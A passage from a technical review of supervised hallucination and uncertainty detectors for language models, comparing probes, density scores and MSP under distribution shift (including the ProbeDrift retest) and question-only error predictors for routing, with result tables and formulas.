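Vazhentsev and colleagues tested transfer with Llama 3.1 8B by holding out one dataset at a time and training on 400 examples from each of the others. The table shows PRR. ROUGE-L measures quality by word overlap with a reference, and AlignScore scores factual consistency with a model.

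| Test set and quality measure | MSP | Hybrid | Regression with MSP | SAPLMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SamSum summaries, ROUGE-L | 0.452 | 0.413 | 0.207 | 0.241 |
| SamSum summaries, AlignScore | 0.218 | 0.229 | 0.314 | 0.075 |
| MedQUAD, ROUGE-L | 0.297 | 0.293 | 0.304 | 0.079 |
| MedQUAD, AlignScore | 0.356 | 0.355 | 0.304 | 0.129 |
| TruthfulQA, AlignScore | 0.277 | 0.283 | 0.122 | 0.009 |
| SciQ, AlignScore | 0.582 | 0.644 | 0.598 | 0.091 |
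| MMLU, accuracy | 0.405 | 0.770 | 0.681 | −0.097 |

The hybrid has the best average rank, 1.71 compared with 2.29 for MSP, and it beats semantic entropy in every row. But in five of the seven rows it is within 0.04 of MSP, and its average gain over MSP drops from 0.057 to 0.006 when MMLU is excluded. Most of its robustness therefore seems to come from MSP, which needs no labels. The transfer test doesn't include the density score on its own, so we can't tell from it how much that score would contribute.

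MMLU is the exception. The hybrid was trained on summaries and free-text answers but no multiple-choice questions, yet it outperformed the version trained on MMLU itself, which scored 0.609. A detector rarely improves when training data from the test domain is removed, so I would want to see the result on a second multiple-choice dataset before relying on it.

The regression with MSP uses the same components as the hybrid but is much less stable. On TruthfulQA, its PRR fell from 0.353 with training on that dataset to 0.122 without it, probably because the regression fits a weight for the sequence probability on the training datasets, and that weight can be wrong on others. Distances can also become less informative in a new domain, because nearly every hidden state may lie far from the cloud whether the answer is right or wrong. Vazhentsev and colleagues acknowledge that supervised methods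 decline significantly in this test and advise care when using them outside the training domain.

### From fabricated names to mathematics

Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, kept the hidden state as the detector's input but changed the labels it was trained on. They wanted to flag invented names, dates and citations while the model was still writing. They wrote or collected more than 20,000 prompts on subjects such as law, medicine and science, and had several models answer at length. Claude 4 Sonnet then searched the web and labeled each entity in the answers as supported or not. A person who checked 50 of these labels agreed with 84% of them. In a separate test, the labeling procedure caught 80.6% of planted errors and wrongly flagged 15.8% of unchanged entities.

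The probe gives each token a probability $p_i$ of belonging to a fabricated entity. In a phrase like "born in 2002", perhaps only the last digits are wrong, so it would be a mistake to insist on a high score for every token. The training loss therefore combines a term for single tokens with a term for the highest-scoring token in each entity $s$:

$$(1-\omega)\sum_i w_i\,\text{BCE}(y_i, p_i) + \omega\sum_s \text{BCE}\bigl(y_s, \max_{i \in s} p_i\bigr).$$

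BCE is the usual loss for right-or-wrong labels, $w_i$ gives tokens inside entities ten times the weight of the rest, and $\omega$ rises from 0 to 1 during training. One version of the probe is linear and leaves the model frozen, while another also trains LoRA adapters. Both were trained on about 25,000 answers, mostly long ones, plus short answers to TriviaQA questions. The table gives AUROC, and the training-free column shows the best of perplexity, token entropy and semantic entropy.

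| Model | Test set | Best training-free score | Linear probe | LoRA probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | LongFact (used in training) | 0.760 | 0.854 | 0.894 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | TriviaQA (used in training) | 0.938 | 0.918 | 0.965 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | HealthBench | 0.665 | 0.856 | 0.896 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MATH | 0.852 | 0.845 | 0.885 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | LongFact (used in training) | 0.714 | 0.867 | 0.905 |
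| Llama 3.3 70B | TriviaQA (used in training) | 0.842 | 0.948 | 0.983 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | HealthBench | 0.647 | 0.873 | 0.906 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | MATH | 0.793 | 0.864 | 0.875 |

The probes performed no worse on HealthBench, a set of health questions they never trained on. But their training prompts already covered medicine, so the questions came from a new source, not a new subject. The same automatic procedure also labelled both sets of answers. A probe could learn that procedure's labelling patterns, including its false positives, which a training-free score cannot do.

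MATH is a much harder test because it has no entities to check and its labels depend on whether the final answer to a problem is right. The LoRA probe still came first with both models, but its lead over the best training-free score was 0.03 and 0.08, compared with 0.23 and 0.26 on HealthBench. The linear probe matched semantic entropy on the smaller model and was 0.07 ahead on the larger. Each solution's score was its highest token score, which tends to rise with the number of tokens. Part of the probes' AUROC could therefore come from harder problems needing longer solutions.

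The TriviaQA scores are high for all methods, partly because Obeso and colleagues kept only questions that the model answered correctly in all five attempts or incorrectly in all five. This removed the questions that it got right only some of the time.

They also trained linear probes on only long or only short answers. On TriviaQA, the probes trained on long answers came within 0.05 of those trained on short ones. On long answers, the probes trained on short answers trailed by about 0.10, and adding more short answers didn't close the gap. This matters to anyone who needs to check long answers, because labels on short ones are much cheaper.

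In a trial on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, Llama 3.3 70B abstained whenever a token's score passed 0.5. Accuracy on the questions it attempted rose from 27.9% to 50.4%, but the share it attempted fell from 76.1% to 19.1%. The model therefore gave fewer than half as many correct answers as before. The trial did not include a training-free score for comparison.

### How the tests differ

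| Detector | Test data | Training data | Largest shift | Training-free baselines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty head | Template prompts about famous things; the model's own answers | One topic, biographies | New topics of the same kind; new languages | Four scores from token probabilities, no sampling |
| Density features | Existing benchmarks | Many datasets, one left out | Free text to multiple choice | MSP and three sampling scores |
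| Entity-level probes | Existing benchmarks | Long answers on many subjects, plus TriviaQA | Factual writing to mathematics | Perplexity, token entropy, semantic entropy |
| ICR Probe | Existing benchmarks | One question-answering dataset | Another question-answering dataset | None in the transfer test itself |

None of the four test sets consists of hallucinations that researchers wrote and had the model repeat, although the uncertainty head's prompts are artificial. The strongest evidence is for the LoRA entity-level probe on MATH, because the task is far from the probe's training data and the probe was compared with semantic entropy. The uncertainty head also clearly beats its baselines on new topics, but those baselines are weaker and the shift is milder.

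Stacey and colleagues surveyed papers on probes published from 2024 onwards and found that no two used the same combination of new datasets for testing. Of these papers, 54% covered only one type of shift, and 46% included no strong training-free baseline. When Stacey and colleagues retested uncertainty heads, density features and entity-level probes, they found little robustness beyond mild shifts.

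### Another model's answers

Obeso and colleagues also tested whether a probe built on one model can check text from another. They trained a LoRA probe on each of five models and ran it on answers from the other four. The AUROC was typically within 0.02 to 0.04 of its value on the probe's own model. Probes built on larger models did better on answers from all the models, and every probe did better on answers from smaller models. Larger models may state correct facts that a smaller model hasn't learned.

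This test changes which model wrote the answers but keeps the domain the same. The five models answered the same test prompts, and their answers were labelled by the same procedure. The probe's features also stay in a familiar form, because the hidden states still come from the model it was built on, which processes the other model's text. The result is consistent with Kapoor and colleagues' experiment on pairs of models, which also suggested that much of what these detectors learn is not specific to one model.

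Labelled answers from one model can also be used to train a probe on another. A probe on Mistral Small 24B did almost as well when trained on Llama 3.1 8B's answers as when trained on Mistral's own, with AUROC differences within 0.02. An operator who switches models may therefore be able to reuse old labelled answers by running them through the new model and fitting a new probe, if the questions stay much the same.

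## Eleven trained methods under five degrees of shift

Each detector in the last section had its own test data and baselines, so their results are hard to compare. Stacey and colleagues retested most of them under a single procedure called ProbeDrift, in a paper first titled *Hidden Failures in Robustness*. They trained more than 2,000 estimators and compared eleven methods with MSP on the same answers.

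### The procedure

ProbeDrift has six test sets. Three have short answers, averaging 2.1 words: SciQ (science questions), TriviaQA and CoQA. The other three have long answers, averaging 37.5 words: PubMedQA (questions about biomedical research) and two sets of news summaries, XSum and CNN/DailyMail. Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B generate the answers. Every estimator trains on 1,800 answers, and only the source of those answers changes.

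| Condition | Training data for a question-answering test set | Training data for a summarisation test set |
|---|---|---|
| In distribution | The same dataset | The same dataset |
| Leave-one-out | 200 answers from each of nine other datasets | 200 answers from each of nine other datasets |
| One dataset, same task | MedQUAD, medical questions with long answers | SamSum, summaries of chats |
| Several datasets, different task | Three summarisation datasets | Six question-answering datasets |
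| One dataset, different task | SamSum | MedQUAD |

The test set stays fixed while the training data changes, so the gap between the first condition and any other is a Target Drop. The correctness labels are AlignScore values from 0 to 1, used for training and, in the main results, for testing.

Seven of the methods are purely supervised. Two are versions of SAPLMA, a small neural network that reads the hidden state from either a middle layer or the last layer. Two are uncertainty heads, one with a single transformer layer and one with two. Two are the density regressions of Vazhentsev and colleagues, which use either the ordinary or the relative Mahalanobis distance. The seventh is Lookback Lens. The other four methods are hybrids that combine a density score with MSP, either by adding MSP as an input to the regression or by using a mixing rule that Vazhentsev and colleagues call HUQ.

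### Short answers

The table gives PRR for Llama-3.1-8B, averaged over the three short-answer test sets.

| Method | In distribution | Leave-one-out | One dataset, same task | Several datasets, different task | One dataset, different task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAPLMA, middle layer | 0.63 | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| SAPLMA, last layer | 0.54 | 0.26 | −0.12 | −0.14 | 0.18 |
| Uncertainty head, one layer | 0.63 | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
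| Uncertainty head, two layers | 0.63 | 0.15 | 0.15 | −0.27 | −0.36 |
| Density | 0.30 | 0.35 | −0.15 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| Relative density | 0.47 | 0.17 | −0.11 | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| Lookback Lens | 0.27 | 0.00 | −0.03 | −0.13 | 0.19 |
| Density, MSP as input | 0.44 | 0.32 | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.23 |
| Relative density, MSP as input | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| HUQ with density | 0.58 | 0.59 | −0.14 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
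| HUQ with relative density | 0.61 | 0.47 | −0.08 | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| MSP | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 |

Even in distribution, training on 1,800 labels helps little here. Six of the eleven methods beat MSP, by at most 0.06. The case for training is weaker still with Gemma-2-9B, where MSP scores 0.64 and the middle-layer probe only 0.58.

| Method, Gemma-2-9B | In distribution | Leave-one-out | One dataset, same task | Several datasets, different task | One dataset, different task |
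|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAPLMA, middle layer | 0.58 | 0.35 | 0.11 | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| Uncertainty head, one layer | 0.66 | 0.34 | 0.18 | −0.11 | 0.16 |
| Relative density, MSP as input | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.24 | 0.52 |
| HUQ with density | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| MSP | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Testing eleven methods on two models under four shifted conditions gives 88 results outside the training distribution. Only one of them beats MSP. On Llama in the leave-one-out condition, HUQ with density has a PRR of 0.59, against 0.57 for MSP. This lead depends on how answers are scored. MSP is ahead by 0.63 to 0.60 when they are scored by word overlap with the reference answer, and by 0.69 to 0.66 when they are scored by exact match. The PRR of HUQ with density drops to −0.14 when MedQUAD is the only training set.

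Stacey and colleagues present the five conditions as steadily harder, but the middle-layer probe does worse on Llama after training on a single dataset of the same task than after training on summaries. Most of the drop comes from one test set. The likely reason is training on MedQUAD, which counts as the same task because it consists of questions and answers. Its answers are long and medical, but the probe is then tested on two-word answers about trivia.

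| Test set | In distribution | Leave-one-out | MedQUAD only | Three summary datasets | SamSum only | MSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.27 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.58 |
| TriviaQA | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.69 |
| CoQA | 0.52 | 0.32 | 0.03 | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.45 |

Answer length, subject, task and the number of training datasets all change between conditions, so the experiment can't isolate which of them causes the drop in performance. The drop is large in every condition beyond leave-one-out, but much smaller on some test sets than on others. On SciQ, the probe matches MSP when trained on a mixed training set.

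### Published methods on common ground

The uncertainty heads perform poorly compared with their original results. Shelmanov and colleagues found that their head kept its whole lead when the topic changed, but here its score falls from 0.63 to 0.17 on Llama in the mildest shifted condition, with particularly poor results on SciQ. However, the original head trained on more than 57,000 labelled claims from long biographies, while the retested one trained on 1,800 answers from nine unrelated datasets. The retest therefore doesn't refute the original result on new topics, but it makes it hard to credit attention features with a general resistance to shift.

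The density hybrids come closer to their published form. Vazhentsev and colleagues had reported good generalisation from a leave-one-out test, and on short answers ProbeDrift largely confirms it: HUQ with density holds up for both models in that condition, then collapses. The design of HUQ may contribute to this, because it brings in the trained score only for unfamiliar answers, which is where a trained score is least reliable. (ProbeDrift has no multiple-choice test set, so the surprising 0.770 that Vazhentsev and colleagues got on MMLU remains unchecked.)

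SAPLMA, by contrast, did much better in Stacey and colleagues' test than in the leave-one-out test of Vazhentsev and colleagues. With Llama-3.1-8B on SciQ, it scored 0.57 in the first and 0.09 in the second. Both tests used the same quality measure and similar training mixtures, so the difference must lie mostly in how each team built the probe. Vazhentsev and colleagues write that they used a middle layer, but Stacey and colleagues list that paper among those that used the last one. Either way, a weak version of SAPLMA is a poor baseline for newer methods.

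Stacey and colleagues also tested the released entity-level LoRA probes of Obeso and colleagues, which averaged 0.38 on short answers and −0.02 on long ones. The probes scored only 0.37 on TriviaQA, well below MSP's 0.69, even though their training data included it. The test was harsh, however, because the probes had learned to flag particular invented names and dates, while Stacey and colleagues treated each whole answer as a single entity and compared the result with AlignScore.

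### Long answers, and who marks them

MSP performs very poorly on the long-answer test sets, which makes it easy to beat in distribution. All seven purely supervised methods do better there with both models.

| Long answers | In distribution | Leave-one-out | One dataset, same task | Several datasets, different task | One dataset, different task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, SAPLMA on middle layer | 0.32 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
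| Llama, MSP | −0.01 | −0.01 | −0.01 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Gemma, SAPLMA on middle layer | 0.32 | 0.01 | 0.10 | −0.05 | 0.04 |
| Gemma, MSP | −0.10 | −0.10 | −0.10 | −0.10 | −0.10 |

Outside the training distribution, none of the eleven methods exceeds 0.12 in any condition. The best of the other training-free scores that Stacey and colleagues tried averages only about 0.10. An operator who wants to rank summaries or paragraph-length medical answers from a new source would have no method that works.

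These findings assume that AlignScore scores long answers accurately, and PubMedQA gives reason to doubt that. Some of Llama's answers on PubMedQA are a bare yes or no and others add an explanation, and AlignScore gives the bare ones low scores. Stacey and colleagues had GPT-5 mark the answers instead, allowing partial credit, and crossed the two sources of labels. These are the results for the middle-layer probe on PubMedQA with Llama.

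| Training labels | Test labels | In distribution | Leave-one-out | Several datasets, different task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlignScore | AlignScore | 0.39 | 0.04 | 0.19 |
| AlignScore | GPT-5 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.06 |
| GPT-5 | AlignScore | −0.08 | −0.11 | 0.13 |
| GPT-5 | GPT-5 | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.46 |

Switching only the test labels from AlignScore to GPT-5 raises the leave-one-out score from 0.04 to 0.32. The probe is the same in both rows, so its ranking had some value that the AlignScore labels didn't capture. Switching the training labels as well doesn't change the leave-one-out score, but it nearly doubles the in-distribution score and raises the different-task score from 0.06 to 0.46. The probe trained on GPT-5 labels is worse than chance in distribution when tested against AlignScore labels. The two sets of labels clearly differ on what counts as a good answer to these questions, and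 much of the apparent failure to transfer was due to labelling.

It is less clear how far to trust the last row. The same judge marked both the training and the test answers, which may favour the probe, as in some of the earlier experiments. GPT-5 also rated only 5% of the PubMedQA answers entirely wrong and another 17% partly wrong, so the scores depend on a small share of the answers. The comparison of labels does not test MSP on the same marks, so it shows how much performance the probe retains but not whether it is the better choice.

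PRR still falls under shift when GPT-5 supplies all the labels. On PubMedQA it falls by a third between the first column and the last. On SciQ and TriviaQA together it falls by slightly more, from 0.86 in distribution to 0.72 in the leave-one-out condition and 0.55 after training on summaries. When AlignScore supplies all the labels, the corresponding figures are 0.69, 0.52 and 0.35.

### Design choices that matter only away from home

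Stacey and colleagues varied one design choice at a time on SciQ, TriviaQA and PubMedQA to find out what makes a probe robust. The rows on layers and tokens are averages over six models, and the rows on architecture are averages over Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B.

| Choice | In distribution | Leave-one-out | Several datasets, different task |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Layer* | | | |
| Twelve layers before the middle | 0.42 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
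| Middle | 0.59 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| Last | 0.55 | 0.21 | 0.05 |
| *Tokens* | | | |
| Average over the answer | 0.59 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| Last token of the answer | 0.57 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| *Architecture, on the middle layer* | | | |
| SAPLMA, four layers | 0.58 | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| SAPLMA, two layers | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.24 |
| Uncertainty head, one layer | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.21 |
| Uncertainty head, two layers | 0.50 | 0.23 | 0.13 |
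| Linear, gradient descent | 0.52 | 0.24 | 0.26 |
| Linear, exact solution | 0.39 | 0.12 | 0.05 |

In-distribution tests show little difference between the middle layer and the last, with PRRs of 0.59 and 0.55. After training on a different task, the middle layer keeps a PRR of 0.20, while the last layer is close to chance. The last layer's hidden state is used to predict the next word, so it may depend more on the wording that a particular dataset calls for. Qwen-2.5-3B did better eight layers after the middle, however, so the middle layer is not best everywhere.

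Averaging over tokens follows the same pattern. The last token of the answer works as well as the average in distribution and in the leave-one-out condition, but much worse after training on a different task. With that training, a random answer token beat the last one on Llama, 0.24 to 0.16, though it was far behind in distribution. Different tokens evidently carry different parts of the signal, and the last one may be unusually tied to how a dataset's answers end.

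Architecture matters much less. With the features held fixed, a linear probe trained by gradient descent does as well on a different task as a four-layer network, and the uncertainty head loses its early advantage. The exception is a linear probe solved exactly by least squares, which does worse. Llama's hidden state has 4,096 numbers and the training set has only 1,800 answers, so an exact solution can fit every label, including the wrong ones. Penalising large weights improved this probe, but it still did worse than the others.

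Srey and colleagues made a similar comparison on seven question-answering datasets, with 19 kinds of feature, and also found that strong in-distribution results are a poor guide to transfer. In their tests, larger probe networks generally transferred worse, whereas Stacey and colleagues found that size had little effect. Compact features, such as the probabilities of the ten most likely tokens, also transferred better across tasks than raw hidden states, whereas Stacey and colleagues found token probabilities less effective than a middle layer as input to a probe. Srey and colleagues included multiple-choice and yes/no questions but no summaries, and token probabilities probably mean much the same thing across tasks whose answers are a word or a letter.

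Small differences in these tables mean little, because the main results come from single training runs and can be very noisy. In a comparison of layers on PubMedQA alone, one layer scored 0.29 after training on a different task, while the nearest layers tested on either side scored 0.01 and 0.00. Doubling the training set for Llama's middle-layer probe lowered its different-task score from 0.30 to 0.17, and doubling it again raised the score to 0.32. A gap of 0.05 between two architectures could easily be chance. The middle layer's advantage over the last layer is more reliable, since it appears on most of the six models and with three quality measures.

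### A signal that moves

Stacey and colleagues looked for the cause of the losses in the hidden states. They used partial least squares to find the two directions in each training set's hidden states that vary most closely with the rank of an answer's AlignScore. They then measured the rank correlation (1 is perfect, 0 is chance) between the resulting predictions and AlignScore on the test answers.

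| Test set | Fitted on the same dataset | Leave-one-out | Several datasets, different task |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.25 |
| TriviaQA | 0.54 | 0.26 | 0.27 |
| PubMedQA | 0.35 | −0.07 | −0.09 |

Poor fitting doesn't explain the low numbers. The leave-one-out directions for PubMedQA had a correlation of 0.62 with AlignScore on their own training answers, higher than the directions fitted on PubMedQA had on theirs. The first column also shows that PubMedQA's hidden states contain usable information, which a fit on the right data recovers. These results support the paper's view that the information remains after the shift but its relation to the hidden state changes.

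For a linear probe, a ranking failure says something about what kind of change this is. Suppose the new domain moved every hidden state by the same amount $\delta$. The probe's raw score would become

$$w \cdot (h + \delta) + b = (w \cdot h + b) + w \cdot \delta,$$

which adds the same constant to every answer. Calibration would suffer, but the order of the answers, and with it the PRR, would stay the same. Something besides a uniform displacement must have happened, and the simplest candidate is that right and wrong answers now differ along another direction.

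*Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) computed the direction that separates right from wrong answers in five models, separately for science questions, biology exam questions and TruthfulQA. It compared these directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for parallel directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. No pair had a similarity above 0.31, and most were between −0.17 and 0.17.

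A rough calculation shows what such angles cost. Let right and wrong answers form two round clouds of equal size, with centres $d$ standard deviations apart. A probe that points at an angle $\theta$ to the line between the centres sees only $d\cos\theta$ of the gap, so

$$AUROC = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d\cos\theta}{\sqrt{2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If a perfectly aimed probe has an AUROC of 0.90, one with a cosine of 0.31 gets 0.65 and one with a cosine of 0.17 gets 0.59. Real hidden states are not round clouds, but the results have about the right size. In *The Confidence Manifold*, probes trained on one dataset scored between 0.39 and 0.66 on others. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* reports that most pairs of probes had cosines below 0.5 and that transfer succeeded only between probes that were aligned.

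Although the directions are nearly perpendicular, a cosine of 0.31 means that two tasks share a small but real component, since two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.016. This fits the earlier evidence for a general signal of correctness mixed with narrower ones. The labels could also explain some of the difference between directions. On PubMedQA, part of the direction that predicts AlignScore probably separates bare answers from explained ones, a distinction that a probe would not learn from any other dataset.

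### Falling back on the model's own probability

If a trained probe is useful near its training data and misleading elsewhere, a system could trust it only on familiar answers. Stacey and colleagues turned this into a rule they call Hybrid Back-Off:

1. Measure the Mahalanobis distance between the new answer's hidden state and the centre of the training answers.
2. Rank that distance among those of the $N$ training answers kept for comparison, and divide the rank by $N+1$. The result, $R$, is near 0 for a very typical answer and near 1 for a very unusual one.
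3. Convert both the probe's uncertainty and MSP's to ranks, so that they share a scale.
4. Average the two, with a weight on MSP of

$$W_{\text{MSP}} = \min(1,\; R + 0.5)$$

and the remaining weight on the probe.

An answer closer to the centre than 90% of the training answers has an $R$ of about 0.1, so MSP gets a weight of 0.6 and the probe 0.4. Beyond the median distance, the probe gets zero weight. The table gives PRR on short answers.

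| Method | In distribution | Leave-one-out | One dataset, same task | Several datasets, different task | One dataset, different task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, middle-layer probe | 0.63 | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| Llama, MSP | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Llama, back-off | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Gemma, middle-layer probe | 0.58 | 0.35 | 0.11 | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| Gemma, MSP | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
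| Gemma, back-off | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

In distribution, the rule beats both MSP and the probe, even though it gives the probe little weight. The values of $R$ for answers from the training distribution should spread evenly between 0 and 1, so half of the answers use MSP alone and the probe's average weight is one eighth. The rule still raised PRR over MSP by 0.09 for Llama and 0.03 for Gemma, which suggests that the two scores make rather different mistakes.

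Under the three larger shifts, the rule's score equals MSP's to two decimals because nearly every answer is unfamiliar, so the rule almost always falls back to MSP. This avoids the harm of using a probe outside its training distribution, but the rule gains nothing from the labels. In the leave-one-out condition, it gains 0.04 on Llama and loses 0.03 on Gemma.

Stacey and colleagues chose the formula over a simpler one that weights MSP by $R$ after comparing the two on SciQ, one of the test sets. On the other two short-answer sets, the chosen formula still scores 0.59 in Llama's leave-one-out condition, against 0.57 for MSP and 0.51 for the simpler formula. They had also chosen the formula's components after seeing which did well on these same datasets, so a test on new data would be more convincing.

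The rule has no useful fallback when MSP is uninformative. On long answers in distribution, it scores 0.20 with Llama and 0.03 with Gemma, while the probe alone scores 0.32 with both. Distance can also miss a harmful shift. It detects hidden states that were rare in training, but trick questions might produce familiar hidden states that now go with wrong answers. The rule would then still give the probe its full share.

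### Why earlier papers disagreed

Stacey and colleagues surveyed 16 earlier papers on supervised estimators, three of which did not test outside the training distribution. They classified the other 13 by the kinds of shift and baselines included, and by whether the proposed method beat all of its baselines on average under shift. They count a training-free baseline as strong if it is based on token probabilities, such as MSP or entropy, and a supervised baseline as strong if it is a simple probe on a middle layer.

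| Result under shift | Papers | With a strong training-free baseline | With a strong supervised baseline | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beat all its baselines | 7 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Did not | 6 | 4 | 2 | 1 |

None of the seven successes was compared with both token probabilities and a simple middle-layer probe, the two most competitive methods in ProbeDrift. The only paper that included both, by Kossen and colleagues on semantic entropy probes, is among the other six. The empty cell is suggestive, but thirteen papers are too few to prove a pattern.

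The size of the shift explains much of the remaining conflict. Three papers reported success against a strong training-free baseline. Of these, Vazhentsev and colleagues used leave-one-out training, and Shelmanov and colleagues moved between similar topics. Obeso and colleagues tested the largest shift of the three, to mathematics, and their lead shrank there. Orgad and colleagues trained on one dataset at a time and found that probes rarely beat the logits. ProbeDrift reproduces both kinds of finding with a single method. On Llama, HUQ with density slightly beats MSP when its 1,800 training answers come from nine datasets, but ranks answers worse than chance when they come from MedQUAD.

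ProbeDrift's short answers are about two words long, which favors MSP because phrasing has little effect on their probability. All the models have fewer than 10 billion parameters, and Stacey and colleagues say they left out larger ones because of the computation required. Model size may matter, since in mathematics the linear probe of Obeso and colleagues beat semantic entropy only on the larger of their two models.

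## Predicting errors from the question alone

The estimators in ProbeDrift all score an answer that the model has already written, but some systems need a score sooner. A *router* sends each question either to a small, cheap model or to a large, expensive one. It saves the most if it can identify the questions the small model is likely to get wrong before that model starts writing.

Two papers trained predictors that need only the question and tested them on new datasets, with nearly opposite results. *Zero-Shot Confidence Estimation for Small LLMs* (Nguyen, 2026) found that one such predictor fell almost to chance, while *No Answer Needed* (Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues, 2025) found that another transferred well to most of the datasets tested. The two predictors had different inputs, which the table lists alongside two training-free scores.

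| Score | Input | Needs correctness labels | Available before the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier on question embeddings | The text of the question | Yes | Yes |
| Pre-answer probe | The answering model's hidden state at the end of the question | Yes | Yes |
| Self-assessment | The model's probability of "yes" when asked if it can answer correctly | No | Yes |
| Log-probability | The model's probabilities for the answer it wrote | No | No |

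A *question-side signal* depends only on features of the question, such as its subject or format, so anyone can compute it without running the answering model. An *answer-side signal* depends on the answer the model wrote. The model's hidden state at the end of the question falls in between, because it encodes the question but may also reflect whether the model has the relevant fact.

None of the three pre-answer scores can distinguish a right answer from a wrong one to the same question. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) separates this ability from the ability to recognise hard questions. Hidden states from early in a model's reasoning added little to a measure of question difficulty when the test compared answers to different questions, but they still distinguished right from wrong answers to the same question.

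### Question embeddings against log-probability

Nguyen's trained predictor, a simplified version of the published router RouteLLM, is a logistic regression on an embedding of the question. For each of three answering models, Nguyen trained it on about 1,000 graded questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten options per question. The main training-free score was the average log-probability of the answer's tokens, which ranks answers the same way perplexity does. The test sets were roughly 950 other MMLU-Pro questions and 500 from TriviaQA. The table gives AUROC.

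| Model | MMLU-Pro, classifier | MMLU-Pro, log-probability | TriviaQA, classifier | TriviaQA, log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.665 | 0.714 | 0.564 | 0.828 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.644 | 0.650 | 0.512 | 0.800 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.676 | 0.678 | 0.562 | 0.717 |
| Mean | 0.662 | 0.681 | 0.546 | 0.782 |

On MMLU-Pro, log-probability clearly leads only with Qwen. The in-distribution figures come from a version of the classifier that also receives the question's similarity to entries in a knowledge base, but this extra input made no real difference, and the mean with embeddings alone is 0.667. More labels would probably not have helped either, since the classifier's learning curve had flattened before 1,000 labels. On TriviaQA, the classifier is close to useless, while log-probability does better than it did in-distribution.

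### A map of easy questions

According to Nguyen, the classifier learns which regions of embedding space contain easy MMLU-Pro questions. TriviaQA questions fall in other regions, where what the classifier learned about difficulty is wrong. Log-probability measures how probable an output is under the model that generated it, so a change in the questions shouldn't affect this measure.

The results strongly support the first half of this explanation. A classifier trained on Qwen's results scored between 0.663 and 0.675 on Llama's and Mistral's, about the same as classifiers trained on those models' own results, so it had learned almost nothing specific to Qwen. Question difficulty is also easy to learn on MMLU-Pro because it varies so much by subject. For example, accuracy was 16% on law questions, compared with more than 30% overall.

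Torti, Rimoldi and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding Geometry Shapes LLM Routing*, took two collections of benchmarks, held out one benchmark at a time, and found the 100 training questions whose embeddings were closest to each held-out question. On average, a single other benchmark supplied 78% of these neighbours in one collection and 84% in the other. That benchmark was rarely the one whose results best predicted which model to choose. A router that relied on the neighbours to choose a model did no better than one that always picked the best single model.

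Nguyen's test changes both the subject and the answer format, which goes from ten options to free text, so it can't show which change makes the classifier's predictions fail. Format seems to matter in some cases. When Torti and colleagues restricted neighbours to questions with the same answer format, their router's score (accuracy minus a penalty for price) rose from 0.662 to 0.697 in one collection but only from 0.753 to 0.758 in the other. Nguyen's classifier had no free-text questions in its training data.

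A change of subject can also make these predictions much worse, even when the format stays the same. In *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025) used a text encoder with 22.7 million parameters to predict Llama-3-8B's errors from the question alone. On ParaRel, a set of short factual questions, the encoder had an AUROC of 0.83. When they divided the same dataset so that the training and test questions covered different subjects, the AUROC fell to 0.58, about as low as that of Nguyen's classifier.

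The second half of Nguyen's explanation is less convincing. If log-probability didn't depend on the questions, its AUROC would have stayed about the same, but it rose by 0.10. Self-assessment's AUROC rose by the same amount, from 0.605 to 0.703. TriviaQA therefore seems to be an easier test for scores that come from the answering model, and the grading may be one reason. Nguyen graded TriviaQA by matching text, while on MMLU-Pro a language model judged between 74% and 97% of the answers because a simple rule couldn't extract the chosen letter. Two such judges disagreed on 13% of a sample, and noisy labels lower the AUROC of any score.

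The self-assessment result also shows that a score can work on TriviaQA without using the answer. The classifier therefore lacked either information from the answering model or training data that resembled the test. Nguyen didn't train a classifier on TriviaQA, so the Target Drop is unknown. Cencerrado and colleagues did, using a different embedding and far more labels, and their classifier scored between 0.76 and 0.85. Question embeddings can therefore predict errors on TriviaQA when the training labels come from TriviaQA.

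### A probe on the model's state before it answers

Cencerrado and colleagues tested six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They recorded the hidden state at the last token of each TriviaQA question, let the model answer, and averaged the hidden states separately for questions it got right and questions it got wrong. The probe is the direction from one average to the other:

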